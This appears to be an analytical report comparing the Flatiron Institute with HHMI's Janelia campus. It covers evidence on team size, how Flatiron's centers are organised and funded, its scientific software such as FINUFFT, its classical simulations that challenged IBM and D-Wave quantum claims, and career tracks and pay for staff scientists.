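The best-known evidence for small teams is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019). They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and asked whether people later treated each one as a fresh start or as an addition to earlier work.

For a given paper, let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite its references but not the paper. The disruption score is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*), which runs from −1 to 1. With *a* = 10, *b* = 5 and *c* = 5, the score is 5/20, or 0.25. The idea is that when a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors stop citing them.

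Wu, Wang and Evans found that smaller teams scored higher on disruptiveness. As teams grew from one person to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this measure, patents by 30 and software projects by 50. Differences in subject explained only a small part of the decline. Most of the effect also appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it can't be explained only by more original scientists preferring to work alone.

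Holst and colleagues (2024) have since pointed out a problem with the score in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a database contains no references for a paper, nobody can appear to cite those references, so *b* and *c* are both zero, and the paper gets a perfect score of 1 if it has even one citation. They were criticising a different finding, that science has become less disruptive over time, but missing references could also distort a comparison of team sizes if they are more common among papers with one or two authors.

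Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which pushes disruption scores toward zero, and teams have grown too. When Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) allowed for this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, the disadvantage of larger teams was very small, and from about eight authors upward the relationship reversed. The original result therefore looks much weaker than its 70-percentile figure suggests.

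There is less research on lab size, which is what Janelia limits. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups: How big should they be?*, studied 398 heads of life-science groups in the United Kingdom. Bigger groups published more, but groups twice the size produced less than twice as much. They estimated that the head contributed about five times as much as an average member. These findings favour spreading money over more small groups, and they fit HHMI's belief that a leader's own time is especially valuable. But the study was observational, and successful scientists tend both to attract more people and to publish more.

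The team-size studies that count authors test Janelia's cap on lab size even less directly. If three Janelia labs with three members each wrote a paper together, Wu, Wang and Evans would count a team of nine. HHMI chose small labs partly to encourage such collaboration between labs.

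## How is the Flatiron Institute organised?

The Simons Foundation organised the Flatiron Institute into centers of about 50 people, each under one or two directors. A center therefore resembles a university department more than a Janelia lab, where a group leader has only a handful of people. Janelia has to persuade these small labs to work together.

### From a meeting in 2012 to an institute in 2016

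In June 2012 the Simons Foundation brought about 20 scientists to the Buttermilk Falls Inn in upstate New York to discuss which large research collaborations it should fund. Most described promising directions in their own fields, but Ingrid Daubechies, a mathematician at Duke University, proposed an institute to develop mathematical tools and software for analysing very large datasets. The foundation had not asked for anything like this, but Jim Simons called it "right up my alley", according to the Simons Foundation's *The Flatiron Institute*, a chapter from its 25th-anniversary book. He had analysed data for much of his career, first as a codebreaker and later at his hedge fund, Renaissance Technologies.

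Simons decided to build the institute in-house so that he could join in the exchange of ideas. Daubechies had imagined that the foundation would set it up elsewhere, and a university would have been the obvious host. Williams, in *'You Get Ideas.' Flatiron Institute Brings Biologists, Astrophysicists, and Coders*, quoted Simons as saying he could "oversee it reasonably", since he had managed people who worked with data. Simons also cited Bell Labs as a partial model, as Janelia's planners had.

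The foundation started small in 2013 by opening the Simons Center for Data Analysis, directed by the New York University mathematician Leslie Greengard, to work on computational biology. Greengard thought universities had no good place for such work. Scientific software can take years to build and yields few papers along the way, so professors often leave the programming to a graduate student. When the student leaves, nobody else knows how to maintain the program.

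In 2016 the foundation turned Greengard's center, which by then had 32 people, into the first part of the Flatiron Institute and added a center for astrophysics. It leased all of 162 Fifth Avenue, across the street from its headquarters, and planned for up to 250 scientists and programmers, according to the Simons Foundation's *New Institute Pushes the Boundaries of Big Data*. About three years later the institute had more than 150.

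Greengard's center opened about a year and a half after the Buttermilk Falls meeting, whereas Janelia took five years. The Simons Foundation could move faster because it had no laboratories to build. It also waited to see how one center did before leasing a building for four centers.

### The five centers

| Center | Opened | Director | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2013, as the Simons Center for Data Analysis | Michael Shelley | Do people with autism fall into groups with different genetics? |
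| Astrophysics | 2016 | Julianne Dalcanton | How does the energy released around black holes affect their galaxies? |
| Quantum physics | 2017 | Antoine Georges, with Andrew Millis as co-director | How do huge numbers of interacting electrons make a material superconducting? |
| Mathematics | 2018 | Leslie Greengard | How can a program tell from a noisy recording when a nerve cell fired? |
| Neuroscience | 2021 | Eero Simoncelli | Could a more realistic model of a nerve cell lead to better AI? |

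For the autism question, the biology center used data on more than 5,000 people from SPARK, a large study supported by the foundation's autism programme. Its researchers fitted a mixture model, a statistical method that can sort people into groups using many traits at once. The Simons Foundation reported in its 2025 annual report that they found at least four groups, and that the genetic differences mostly affected different biological processes in each group. The institute's computational biologists therefore relied on the foundation's older, grant-making side for their data.

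The quantum physics center works on the many-body problem. Even a small piece of material contains about 10²¹ electrons, which all affect one another, so nobody can calculate their behaviour directly. The center's researchers look for approximations good enough to predict what a material will do, and hope eventually to design new materials.

### How the foundation chose the last two fields

The foundation first planned four centers. By 2017 it had three and was looking for a subject for the fourth. It held workshops on several candidates, including earth sciences and neuroscience, but Jim Simons said "none seemed quite right". The directors of the three centers then suggested mathematics. Simons was doubtful at first, but they persuaded him that a mathematics center would connect the others because its methods would be useful to all of them. Greengard's willingness to leave the biology center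 and run it settled the matter, according to Philanthropy New York's *Simons Foundation Announces Launch of the Center for Computational Mathematics* (2018).

David Spergel, who then ran the astrophysics center, gave an example of why this might work. In the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute*, an early profile, he said that biologists studying cells and astrophysicists studying galaxies both simulate moving fluids with the same fundamental equations. A faster way to solve those equations can help both groups.

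It is harder to judge how often the centers work together in practice. The institute's home page features three collaborative efforts. Machine learning involves all five centers, and a project on how molecules function involves biology and mathematics. The third project tries to work out the initial conditions of the universe, and in it the astrophysics center works with nine outside institutions but no other Flatiron center. Three examples are limited evidence, but the third shows that the center's astrophysicists still need colleagues in their own field elsewhere.

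The biology center had included a neuroscience group since at least 2016. Within about a year of choosing mathematics, the foundation was also planning a fifth center, for neuroscience. Simoncelli, who had been an HHMI Investigator for 20 years, became the neuroscience center's first director. The foundation said at the time that five centers would bring the institute to its planned capacity.

### Newer initiatives

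The foundation has since added subjects on a smaller scale. In July 2024 it started an initiative on catalysts, substances that speed up chemical reactions without being used up. Catalysts are still hard to design because a useful prediction has to cover both the movement of single electrons and the behaviour of large collections of atoms over far longer times. The initiative began with eight people and should grow to about 25, according to the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Launches Initiative for Computational Catalysis* (2024). It is the first in a programme that gives each initiative money and space for ten years.

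When the co-directors started, Angel Rubio was also managing director of a Max Planck Institute in Germany, and Timothy Berkelbach was also a professor at Columbia University. They planned to work with outside laboratories that can test their predictions, since Flatiron has no laboratories of its own.

Another effort, Polymathic AI, grew out of work at the institute. Its researchers hope that a large AI model trained on one science's data will also be useful in another.

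### The Scientific Computing Core

The Scientific Computing Core runs the institute's computers and helps researchers use them. Its co-directors are Nick Carriero, who came from Yale, and Ian Fisk, who came from the particle physics laboratory CERN. Around 2019 it had only nine software engineers and data scientists, but the centers also employ their own programmers.

In the institute's early days, its Scientific Computing Core ran about 4,200 processor cores in the building. Its main cluster, Rusty, now has about 140,000, according to the Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Summer Workshops*, a set of training slides. Rusty also has 678 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models. If Flatiron has about 250 researchers, that comes to about 560 cores and almost three GPUs each. A separate cluster, Popeye, adds about 42,000 cores. It is at the San Diego Supercomputer Center,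 which manages it jointly with the institute, according to the Simons Foundation's *Scientific Computing Core*.

Computers like these age quickly, so a donor who wants scientists to have good computers has to keep buying new ones. One of Flatiron's machines ranked 283rd on TOP500's list of the world's fastest supercomputers in June 2025 and 315th in November, although its speed had not changed.

To run a calculation, a researcher submits a short file to a queue, stating how many cores, how much memory and how much time the job needs. A scheduling program called Slurm then finds free machines. Small requests tend to start sooner, which gives researchers a reason to request only what they need. Each center has its own queue for large jobs, and all centers share a general queue for tests. Once a year, researchers also estimate how much storage, processor time and GPU time they will use on each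 cluster, and they can check their use against the estimate. This is much less work than the competitive proposals many university scientists have to write for time on a national supercomputer.

The core's staff also help researchers rewrite their programs. A program that works on a laptop may run badly on a thousand processors unless someone divides the calculation into parts and keeps all the processors in use. Greengard said that university scientists usually get little support with this and find it "somewhat painful".

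### Who decides?

The Simons Foundation's board is responsible for oversight and long-term strategy. Marilyn Simons chairs it, and it has had 15 trustees since the astrophysicist Lars Bildsten joined in October 2026 (Simons Foundation, 2026). Ten are scientists or mathematicians, including Daubechies.

Spergel, as president, oversees both the grants and the institute. Before him, Jim Simons made the major decisions about research directions, as Spergel told Galvin in *There Are Two Possible Futures for American Science*. Simons also recruited the center directors. Spergel led a half-day meeting on computational astrophysics at the foundation, and Simons offered him the job that day. Greengard got his offer by email a few days after giving a talk. Simons said he liked to find good leaders and then "let them carry the ball". This was probably safer for him than for most donors, because he was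 an accomplished mathematician and could judge much of the work himself.

In 2018 Georges was managing director of the institute as well as head of quantum physics. The institute no longer seems to have an overall head, so the center directors presumably answer to Spergel or to the foundation's chief science officer. The institute has its own scientific advisory board.

Center directors lead the research in their fields, and most of it happens in smaller groups. The astrophysics center began with two groups and now has eight, on subjects from exoplanets to gravitational waves, according to the Simons Foundation's *Galaxy Formation Group Members*. The foundation says part of that center's mission is to concentrate on problems that Flatiron is "uniquely positioned to solve". This is similar to Janelia's deletion test, except that the center does not ask whether somebody else would solve the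 problem a little later.

### University posts, visitors and outside grants

Many of Flatiron's senior scientists also hold posts at New York University, Columbia, Princeton or Stony Brook. "Our unfair advantage is New York," Spergel said at the opening ceremony (Simons Foundation, *Gov. Andrew Cuomo Joins Jim and Marilyn Simons to Dedicate Flatiron Institute*). In the early years, Rachel Somerville of Rutgers and Greg Bryan of Columbia, who both held joint posts, led the galaxy formation group.

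The astrophysics center and the City University of New York (CUNY) recently advertised a job in which an astrophysicist splits each week or year equally between them for three years, then becomes a full-time professor at CUNY, according to the Simons Foundation's *Joint CUNY* (2026). The astrophysicist therefore knows from the start where they will work next, unlike a Janelia group leader nearing the end of a term. The foundation is paying for 55 faculty positions at universities in New York State for three years, and the CUNY job seems to be one of them.

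Visitors provide another link. The astrophysics center pays established scientists to visit for one to 12 months, five on average, according to the Simons Foundation's *Sabbatical and Long Term Visitor, Center for Computational Astrophysics* (2025). Applicants have to name the people at the center they want to work with, which should discourage those who mainly want a place to work alone.

Flatiron's public position on outside grants is looser than Janelia's. When the institute opened, Marilyn Simons said that its scientists "needn't be distracted by applying for grants", which is not a ban. A rule as strict as Janelia's would be awkward for people with joint posts. For example, CUNY expects whoever takes its joint post with Flatiron to build an externally funded research programme, and that person would presumably hold any grants through the university.

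### Comparison with Janelia

A Flatiron director can put a large group on one problem, such as Somerville's simulations of galaxies, which she called too big for any one researcher. Janelia needs a project team for work on that scale. But Flatiron's arrangement gives a few people a lot of power. If the foundation picks a bad director, about a fifth of the institute may suffer, whereas a bad group leader at Janelia affects one of 48 labs. Janelia's early-career group leaders also run their own labs from the first day, while a young Flatiron scientist usually joins someone else's group.

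Most of Janelia's biologists work in wet laboratories, where people handle animals, cells and chemicals, so Janelia is slow to change direction. HHMI is giving its rodent labs about three years to close, while a Flatiron scientist can take up a new question on the same computers. But Flatiron's scientists depend on other people's experiments, and Greengard said that outside collaborators influence which questions his biologists take on. At Janelia, a theorist who needs a new measurement may be able to get it from a lab down the hall.

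Anyone at Janelia who wanted to work half the week at a university would have a long drive, but Flatiron is in a city full of universities, so its recruits could keep their professorships. That probably made it easier for Flatiron to hire senior people, although some of them work there only part-time.

Flatiron's five centers have no closing date, unlike Janelia's 15-year research areas. A scientist may find it easier to commit to a center that will still be there in 20 years. The foundation can also change a center gradually by starting and ending groups inside it. But with five permanent centers and a building planned for about 250 people, Flatiron has little room for a sixth field unless an old one shrinks. The ten-year initiatives are a compromise between the two approaches. The foundation will first have to decide whether to end an initiative on schedule in 2034, when the catalysis initiative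 reaches ten years.

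## What software and ideas has the Flatiron Institute produced, and how?

The Flatiron Institute's founders wanted it to maintain scientific software better than universities do. It gives its programs away, and other researchers use them on brain recordings, MRI scans and telescope data. Its physicists have used ordinary computers to challenge two companies' claims about quantum computers.

### Why universities neglect upkeep

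Scientific software needs upkeep even if its mathematics never changes. Someone has to repair it when a new version of Python or a new kind of processor breaks it, fix the errors users find, and answer their questions.

Grants rarely pay for software maintenance. According to *Cycling on the Freeway*, an article about neuroscience software, reviewers at the National Institutes of Health rank proposals to maintain existing software alongside proposals for new software, based on innovation. A plan to keep a ten-year-old program running will usually do badly on that measure. Maintenance also does little for a researcher's career. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) argues that it may eventually bring citations, but far less credit for the effort than publishing a new paper.

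Research software can also lose its developers. In *On credit attribution and research software*, Sciarra (2026) published the record of changes to CL2QCD, a particle physics program he worked on in Frankfurt. The person who made 41% of the changes stopped in early 2016, and the next most active contributor had stopped the year before. None of the ten people listed has changed anything since February 2021. Sciarra was writing as one party to a dispute with former colleagues, who had published a study without making him an author, although he said it used his software and his idea. By his account, a German ombuds committee decided that acknowledgements and a citation were enough. Even if the committee was right, a young physicist who reads about the case may well decide to spend less time on software.

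*Evolving funding strategies for research software* describes how funders have begun to move from paying for software as a by-product of research to funding it through dedicated programmes, such as the one that set up the UK's Software Sustainability Institute. But *Cycling on the Freeway* argues that many such grants still favour new features, and that most of the incentive to maintain a program disappears when the grant ends.

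Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, studied 18,247 public scientific programs and counted a program as abandoned if nobody had changed it for six months. Over a 15-year window, the average program lasted 6.4 years. Code written for one publication lasted 3.9 years, and code that serves several fields lasted 7.4. After allowing for differences such as size and age, programs with university contributors had an 8% higher risk of abandonment, and those with government contributors had a 14% lower risk. Scientific programs also outlived similar non-scientific ones.

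An 8% difference is small for a problem that people complain about so much. But the measure is crude, because it counts finished programs as abandoned and identifies university contributors by .edu email addresses, which few universities outside the United States use. The result for government is probably more relevant to Flatiron, because national laboratories, like Flatiron, can employ professional programmers for decades.

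### Research software engineers

A research software engineer is a professional programmer who writes software for scientific research. Much of the job is testing, maintenance and project management, according to *Ten simple rules for PIs to integrate Research Software Engineering* (2025). Some universities employ these engineers too.

Flatiron's neuroscience center has a group of four people, all with doctorates in neuroscience or a closely related field. According to the Flatiron Institute, they aim to make solid software packages that others can build on, "rather than chasing cutting-edge research". An assistant professor who stated that aim in a tenure application would risk being turned down.

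The foundation pays these engineers, so they can spend a year on repairs without needing a grant or a publishable result to justify it. They also work beside scientists who use the programs. If a program fails on an unusual recording, the scientist can show the problem to the person who wrote the code, who knows enough neuroscience to understand why the recording matters. When a student or visitor leaves, someone who understands the program usually remains.

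At the mathematics center, the same person may invent a method and write the software for it. Greengard planned from the start to combine these two kinds of work, according to the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Launches Center for Computational Mathematics* (2018).

### How FINUFFT works

One of the mathematics center's main products is FINUFFT, the Flatiron Institute Nonuniform Fast Fourier Transform library. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, is quick but needs evenly spaced measurements. FINUFFT handles the unevenly spaced measurements that MRI scanners and groups of radio telescopes often produce.

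Suppose there are *M* measurements, with strengths *c*₁ to *c*_M_ at positions *x*₁ to *x*_M_. For each of *N* whole-number frequencies *k*, the program has to compute

*f*(*k*) = Σ *c*ⱼ exp(i*kx*ⱼ), summed over *j* = 1 to *M*.

The exponential is a complex number that shows how far wave *k* is through its cycle at position *x*ⱼ. Computing the sum directly takes *N* × *M* terms. For a million measurements and a million frequencies, that is a trillion terms, which would take a processor that handles a billion a second almost 17 minutes.

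In *A parallel non-uniform fast Fourier transform library* (2018), Barnett, Magland and af Klinteberg used a known three-step shortcut that gives an approximate answer as accurate as the user requests.

1. **Spread.** The program sets up an even grid with twice as many points as there are frequencies. It smears each measurement over a few nearby grid points, using a smooth bump called a kernel. The kernel's width in grid points, *w*, is the number of correct digits the user wants plus one, so six digits need a width of seven.
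2. **Transform.** The program runs an ordinary FFT on the grid.
3. **Correct.** Smearing weakens some frequencies more than others, by amounts that depend only on the kernel. The program keeps the *N* frequencies it needs and divides each one by the kernel's own Fourier transform to undo the effect.

The grid needs more points than the answer has frequencies because frequencies *k* and *k* + 2*N* have the same values on a grid of 2*N* points. A good kernel contains almost nothing at the higher frequency, so this overlap adds very little false signal.

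For the same million measurements and million frequencies, in one dimension and to six digits, the main operations are:

| Step | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sum | *NM* | 1,000,000 million |
| Spread | *wM*, with *w* = 7 | 7 million |
| Transform | 2*N* log₂(2*N*) | 42 million |
| Correct | 13*N* to find the kernel's transform, then *N* divisions | 14 million |
| Total for the three steps | | 63 million |

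The shortcut needs about 16,000 times fewer operations, though the actual speed-up will differ because some operations take longer than others. FINUFFT typically processes between one million and 100 million points a second on an ordinary processor, according to the Flatiron Institute, so this job should take a second at most.

### What the engineering added

The three-step method dates from the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues contributed a new kernel, exp(*β*(√(1 − *z*²) − 1)), where *z* runs from −1 to 1 across the kernel and *β* is 2.3 times its width in grid points. To get 12 correct digits, a kernel shaped like a bell curve has to be about 24 grid points wide, while theirs needs only 13. In three dimensions, each measurement involves 2,197 grid points instead of 13,824. An older kernel was just as narrow, but theirs was simpler and faster to compute.

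They gained at least as much from careful programming. Sorting the measurements so that the processor works on neighbouring ones together made spreading 2 to 10 times faster. They also divided the work differently from NFFT, an established library from Chemnitz in Germany. NFFT gave each processor thread an equal slice of the grid, so when the measurements were clustered, a couple of threads did nearly all the work. FINUFFT instead gives threads batches of up to 10,000 measurements. In a test with 300 million clustered points, FINUFFT took 14.6 seconds, while NFFT took 125 seconds plus 67 seconds of preparation. NFFT also used almost eight times as much extra memory.

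The developers ran these tests themselves. On one type of one-dimensional transform, NFFT was about twice as fast as FINUFFT if NFFT's preparation time was not counted. *Optimization of gridding algorithms for FFT by vector optimization* (2025), by outside researchers, calls FINUFFT the most efficient program of its kind for ordinary processors that they knew of, but reports another that was faster on their hardware.

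A library stays competitive only if somebody keeps working on it. In version 2.5.0, Flatiron replaced the 2018 kernel on ordinary processors with one that mathematicians had studied since the 1960s but found awkward to compute. By June 2026 the project had automatic tests on 11 platforms and 3,638 recorded changes, according to the Flatiron Institute, though few of those changes could have led to a paper.

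### Who wrote FINUFFT and who uses it

Jeremy Magland and Alex Barnett started FINUFFT at Flatiron in early 2017, according to the Flatiron Institute's *Acknowledgments*. Greengard and June-Yub Lee had already written a similar but simpler library that used one processor core. Several outsiders contributed code to FINUFFT, including Ludvig af Klinteberg, then at Simon Fraser University in Canada.

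Melody Shih, a summer intern and New York University graduate student, wrote most of the version for GPUs, which Flatiron released in 2021. She moved to the chipmaker Nvidia the next year. At a university, work on the program might have stopped when she left, but Flatiron's developers merged it into the main library and extended it to more kinds of transform.

The Flatiron Institute's *Dependent packages, wrappers, users, and citations* lists programs for MRI, electron microscopy and astronomy that rely on FINUFFT. Kazu Akiyama used one of them, SMILI, to reconstruct the 2019 image of a black hole. A French brain-imaging group found the GPU version of FINUFFT much faster than its competitors.

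The available counts of FINUFFT's use are modest. Sixteen Python packages depended on it in 2025. Its Julia version had 498 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026, according to *finufft_jll*, a page of download statistics. Automated systems make some of those downloads, so fewer than 498 people may have downloaded it. But some people may use FINUFFT without knowing it, because it is part of SMILI.

### Codes that came from elsewhere

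Flatiron also hired people who had already started important software projects. Miles Stoudenmire and Steven White began ITensor, a library for simulating quantum systems, at the University of California, Irvine. Stoudenmire and Matthew Fishman continued it at Flatiron and produced a new version in Julia. Olivier Parcollet and colleagues in France started TRIQS, a set of tools for calculating how electrons interact in materials, and he now develops it at Flatiron. One TRIQS program uses FINUFFT, a small sign that the mathematics center connects the others, as its founders hoped.

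The neuroscience engineers' packages include pynapple, which analyses recordings of nerve cells, and NeMoS, which fits statistical models to the times when nerve cells fire. Guillaume Viejo worked on pynapple as a postdoc in Montreal and brought it with him to Flatiron. NeMoS started at Flatiron.

CaImAn finds individual nerve cells in microscope films and estimates when each one was active. Eftychios Pnevmatikakis had worked on its central method at Columbia before a team at Flatiron's biology center turned it into a full package. In March 2026, CaImAn had 718 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and FINUFFT had 408, according to the Flatiron Institute. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. The engineer who helped maintain CaImAn has since left the neuroscience group, which does not list CaImAn among its current projects. Paying salaries makes it easier to keep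 a program going, but the institute still has to replace people who leave and decide which programs its staff should work on.

A fair account should not credit Flatiron with inventing ITensor or TRIQS. It gave their developers a place to keep working on them.

### Simulating IBM's quantum experiment

In 2023 IBM used a processor with 127 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to simulate a grid of tiny magnets that were repeatedly kicked. The processor makes errors, so IBM ran the experiment at several noise levels and extrapolated to zero noise. A direct simulation on an ordinary computer would have to store 2¹²⁷ numbers, or about 10³⁸. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of the field, explains that exact simulation was impossible for one of the hardest measurements, which involved 17 qubits at once, so IBM had to compare its results with approximate methods.

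Tindall, Fishman and colleagues (2023) simulated the same system with a tensor network in *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's Eagle kicked Ising experiment*. A tensor network replaces the enormous list of numbers with a small table for each qubit and links between the tables of neighbouring qubits. Larger links can represent stronger quantum correlations but take more memory and time.

Even then, combining all the tables exactly would take too long. Tindall and colleagues used belief propagation, which estimates, for each link, a short summary of everything on the other side. The program updates these summaries until they stop changing. The result is exact if the network has no loops. IBM's network has loops, but each passes through 12 qubits, so the network around any one qubit looks much like a branching tree.

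The simulation was significantly more accurate than IBM's processor, and it also worked for an infinitely large grid. IBM had described its experiment as evidence that a quantum computer could be useful and as beyond brute-force classical computation. Tindall and colleagues did not use brute force, so their result does not contradict the second claim, but it does show that the answer could be obtained without a quantum computer.

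Flatiron was well placed to do this work because two of the four authors, Stoudenmire and Fishman, knew tensor-network software as well as anyone. But within about three months, *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's largest quantum processors* (Patra, 2023) reported simulations of the same experiment with a different tensor-network method, at sizes up to 1,121 qubits. Because somebody else did similar work so soon, Flatiron's result does poorly on Janelia's deletion test.

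### The dispute with D-Wave

D-Wave builds quantum annealers, machines that slowly change the forces on many qubits instead of running a sequence of separate operations. In 2025 its researchers claimed to have simulated disordered magnets that classical methods could not. Their experiments covered two- and three-dimensional grids, as well as networks with so many long-range links that physicists call them infinite-dimensional.

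Tindall and others responded with *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025). They matched the tensor network's shape to the grid's and reported accurate, efficient simulations with hundreds of qubits.

D-Wave replied in a *Comment on* the paper (2025). It called the simulations impressive and agreed that some had lower errors than its own machine. But it said they covered only some of its experiments, and so had narrowed its claim without overturning it. This seems a fair reading, since the Flatiron paper's title leaves out the infinite-dimensional networks. D-Wave also proposed using both quantum and classical computers to find where classical methods fail. *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor* (2025) takes this approach, using a quantum processor to check the classical methods.

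### Fitting a billion measurements

The mathematics center has produced a less contentious result on Gaussian process regression, which draws a smooth curve or surface through scattered, noisy measurements and estimates the uncertainty at each point. The textbook method solves one equation for each measurement, and the work grows with the cube of the number of measurements. A billion measurements would need about 10²⁷ operations, which would take the fastest supercomputers years.

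Barnett, Philip Greengard and Manas Rachh instead described the surface as a sum of waves with evenly spaced frequencies. The number of unknowns then depends on how many waves the surface needs, not on the number of measurements. FINUFFT quickly computes the sums that relate the waves to the measurements. According to the Flatiron Institute, a desktop computer can use this method to fit a billion points in two dimensions in about two minutes. Astronomers have started to use it. Barnett helped both write the library and develop the method, a combination Leslie Greengard wanted the center to encourage.

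### If the foundation stopped paying

Users would notice very little at first. Existing copies of FINUFFT would still work, and its open licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. Problems would build up as new processors and new versions of Python appeared. Barnett is listed as FINUFFT's main developer and maintainer. If he took a job with other duties, someone would have to replace him or the library would slowly become harder to install.

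In *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job*, Littauer, Wilson and colleagues (2025) advise developers to plan for a successor and keep copies in several places. They also suggest finding a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that can receive donations for a project and give it a home outside any single research organisation.

FINUFFT would have a reasonable chance of surviving without Flatiron's support. It has experienced contributors elsewhere, and some users could switch to another library. Malviya Thakur and colleagues also found that programs survive longer when other programs depend on them. ITensor and TRIQS began at other institutions and could probably find developers there again. The neuroscience packages look more vulnerable because four engineers do much of the work.

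But if the whole institute closed, all these programs would lose their staff at the same time. Littauer and colleagues warn that when a department shuts or a field loses its funding, too many people need help at once for the rest of the community to absorb the loss. Software projects at universities are often short of money, but they rarely all depend on the same funder. According to the Simons Foundation, Jim Simons said he had every reason to believe the institute would last "far into the future", but that decision now belongs to the foundation's trustees. They could reduce the risk by finding fiscal sponsors for the most widely used codes while the institute still has engineers to manage the move.

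## What careers do staff scientists, engineers and fellows have?

Most researchers at both campuses do not run their own group. Some are postdocs or fellows who will soon have to leave, while others can stay for much of a career. Few universities offer jobs like those of the engineers who maintain Flatiron's neuroscience software packages or the protein engineers on Janelia's sensor team.

### Why universities have few lasting research jobs

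Bourne (2013), in *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, called it an axiom of American biomedicine that students and postdocs, paid from research grants, should make up most of a lab's workforce. He thought this practice drove a feedback loop that harmed training and research. A professor who trains one PhD student every two years for 30 years produces 15 new scientists, only one of whom can eventually take the professor's job.

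Alberts and colleagues made a well-known version of this complaint in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014). They blamed falling funding, salaries that depend on temporary grants, extreme competition, and trainee jobs that keep getting longer, according to *Overwhelmed and Unnoticed*, a 2026 review of burnout among biomedical scientists.

The problem had built up over decades. In the early 1980s, 44% of American biomedical PhDs were tenured or tenure-track professors, according to *From goal to outcome*, a study of PhD careers. Over about 50 years, the number of life-science PhDs working in the United States quadrupled, but the number of faculty jobs did not increase as much. Biotechnology companies hired many of the PhDs who did not become professors.

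Newer figures are a little more encouraging for staff scientists. *Postdoc and nonfaculty researcher employment, by field*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists 69,877 postdocs and 35,142 nonfaculty researchers (people with doctorates who are neither postdocs nor professors) for 2024. The number of nonfaculty researchers had grown by 18.5% since 2020 and the number of postdocs by 6.4%, but there were still about two postdocs for each nonfaculty researcher. Many nonfaculty researchers presumably depend on grants too, so not all of their jobs will last.

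### Who works at Janelia?

In 2019, half of the 190 people in Janelia's labs were postdocs, 40% were scientific staff and 10% were PhD students, according to Rubin and O'Shea. That is about 95 postdocs, 76 staff and 19 students. Project teams and shared resources employed almost only staff. If Janelia's total of just over 350 scientists included its 41 group leaders, these groups had about 120 people, and the campus had roughly two staff scientists for every postdoc, the reverse of the national ratio. Some of Janelia's staff probably lack doctorates, which would make this comparison somewhat too favorable to Janelia.

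Three-quarters of the Janelia researchers with six-figure salaries were not group leaders. If all 41 group leaders earned that much, so did about 120 other researchers. A scientist could earn a good salary at Janelia without heading a lab, which is much harder at a university.

According to Janelia, a project scientist leads a project team, and the one in charge of the sensor team directs all the team's work and reports on it. In 2025 HHMI advertised a senior post, AI Scientist, for a recognised leader in the field (HHMI's *AI Scientist*). Research specialists do more of the daily work, such as running an electron microscope for other people's experiments.

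HHMI's titles can be confusing. Its Freeman Hrabowski Scholars run labs at universities, not at Janelia. HHMI's *Consulting for Companies General Policy* counts Janelia's Principal Scientists and Fellows as laboratory heads. Theory Fellows, a separate category, are early-career scientists with backgrounds in mathematics, physics, computer science or engineering. They get three years to develop their own ideas, with one or more group leaders as mentors, and can start collaborations with experimental labs to test their theories. Janelia lists six of them.

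### The Flatiron grades

Flatiron's grades look more like a university's. A research fellow is a postdoc, and the grades above that are associate research scientist, research scientist and senior research scientist. Flatiron Institute's *Careers* page compares the top two grades to tenured professors in qualifications and experience. Senior research scientists oversee groups and report to the center director.

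The Flatiron Institute has a parallel career track for scientists who develop software. Its careers page lists data scientists, who generally have a PhD and develop software tools and algorithms, and its mathematics center advertises a grade called Research Scientist – Software. Scientists in that grade have the same pay range as other research scientists, a research budget, and a part in choosing and reviewing staff. They are also expected to lead their own research, and the institute accepts software as one way to share the results. Software engineers are a separate group and work for either one center or the Scientific Computing Core.

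The table gives terms and pay from recent notices. The figures for Flatiron come from different centers, which may not all pay the same.

| Post | Length of appointment | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Janelia postdoc | One year at a time, up to five | $74,200 in the first year after a PhD |
| Janelia Theory Fellow | Three years | Not stated |
| Janelia Scientific Computing Associate | Two years, perhaps a third | $90,000 |
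| Janelia research specialist with a PhD | Can be long-term, without tenure | $70,290 to $114,180 |
| Flatiron research fellow | Two years, perhaps a third | $95,000 |
| Flatiron associate research scientist | Three years, perhaps three more | $130,000 to $165,000 |
| Flatiron research scientist, including software | No fixed end | $155,000 to $215,000 |
| Flatiron senior research scientist, including software | No fixed end | $250,000 to $315,000 |

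The postdoc salary figure comes from HHMI. The specialist figure comes from Janelia's *Research Specialist, Tavakoli Lab*, a 2025 notice under which new hires usually start below $87,800. Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Research Fellow Opportunities* gives the salary for astrophysics fellows starting in 2027, and its *Associate Research Scientist/Research Scientist (Open Rank), Initiative for Computational Catalysis* gives the terms for associates.

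A new fellow at Flatiron earns about $21,000 more than a new postdoc at Janelia, though rent in Manhattan could easily use up the difference. Both employers offer some housing.

### Is any of these jobs permanent?

Janelia offers staff long careers, but no position there is permanent or tenured. Rubin and O'Shea wrote that this is true of HHMI positions at every level.

Flatiron comes closer to offering permanent jobs. In *Flatiron Institute hiring postdocs, research scientists, interns*, Carpenter (2022), who leads the institute's computational statistics group, described the institute's research scientist and software engineering jobs as permanent. The institute itself uses the more careful phrase "generally not a term-limited position". A job without an end date is less secure than tenure because the employer can still close the programme. For example, the catalysis initiative advertises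 research scientist posts with no term limit, but the initiative is due to last only ten years. The foundation may well move the initiative's permanent scientists to other centers in 2034, but the job notice includes no commitment to do so.

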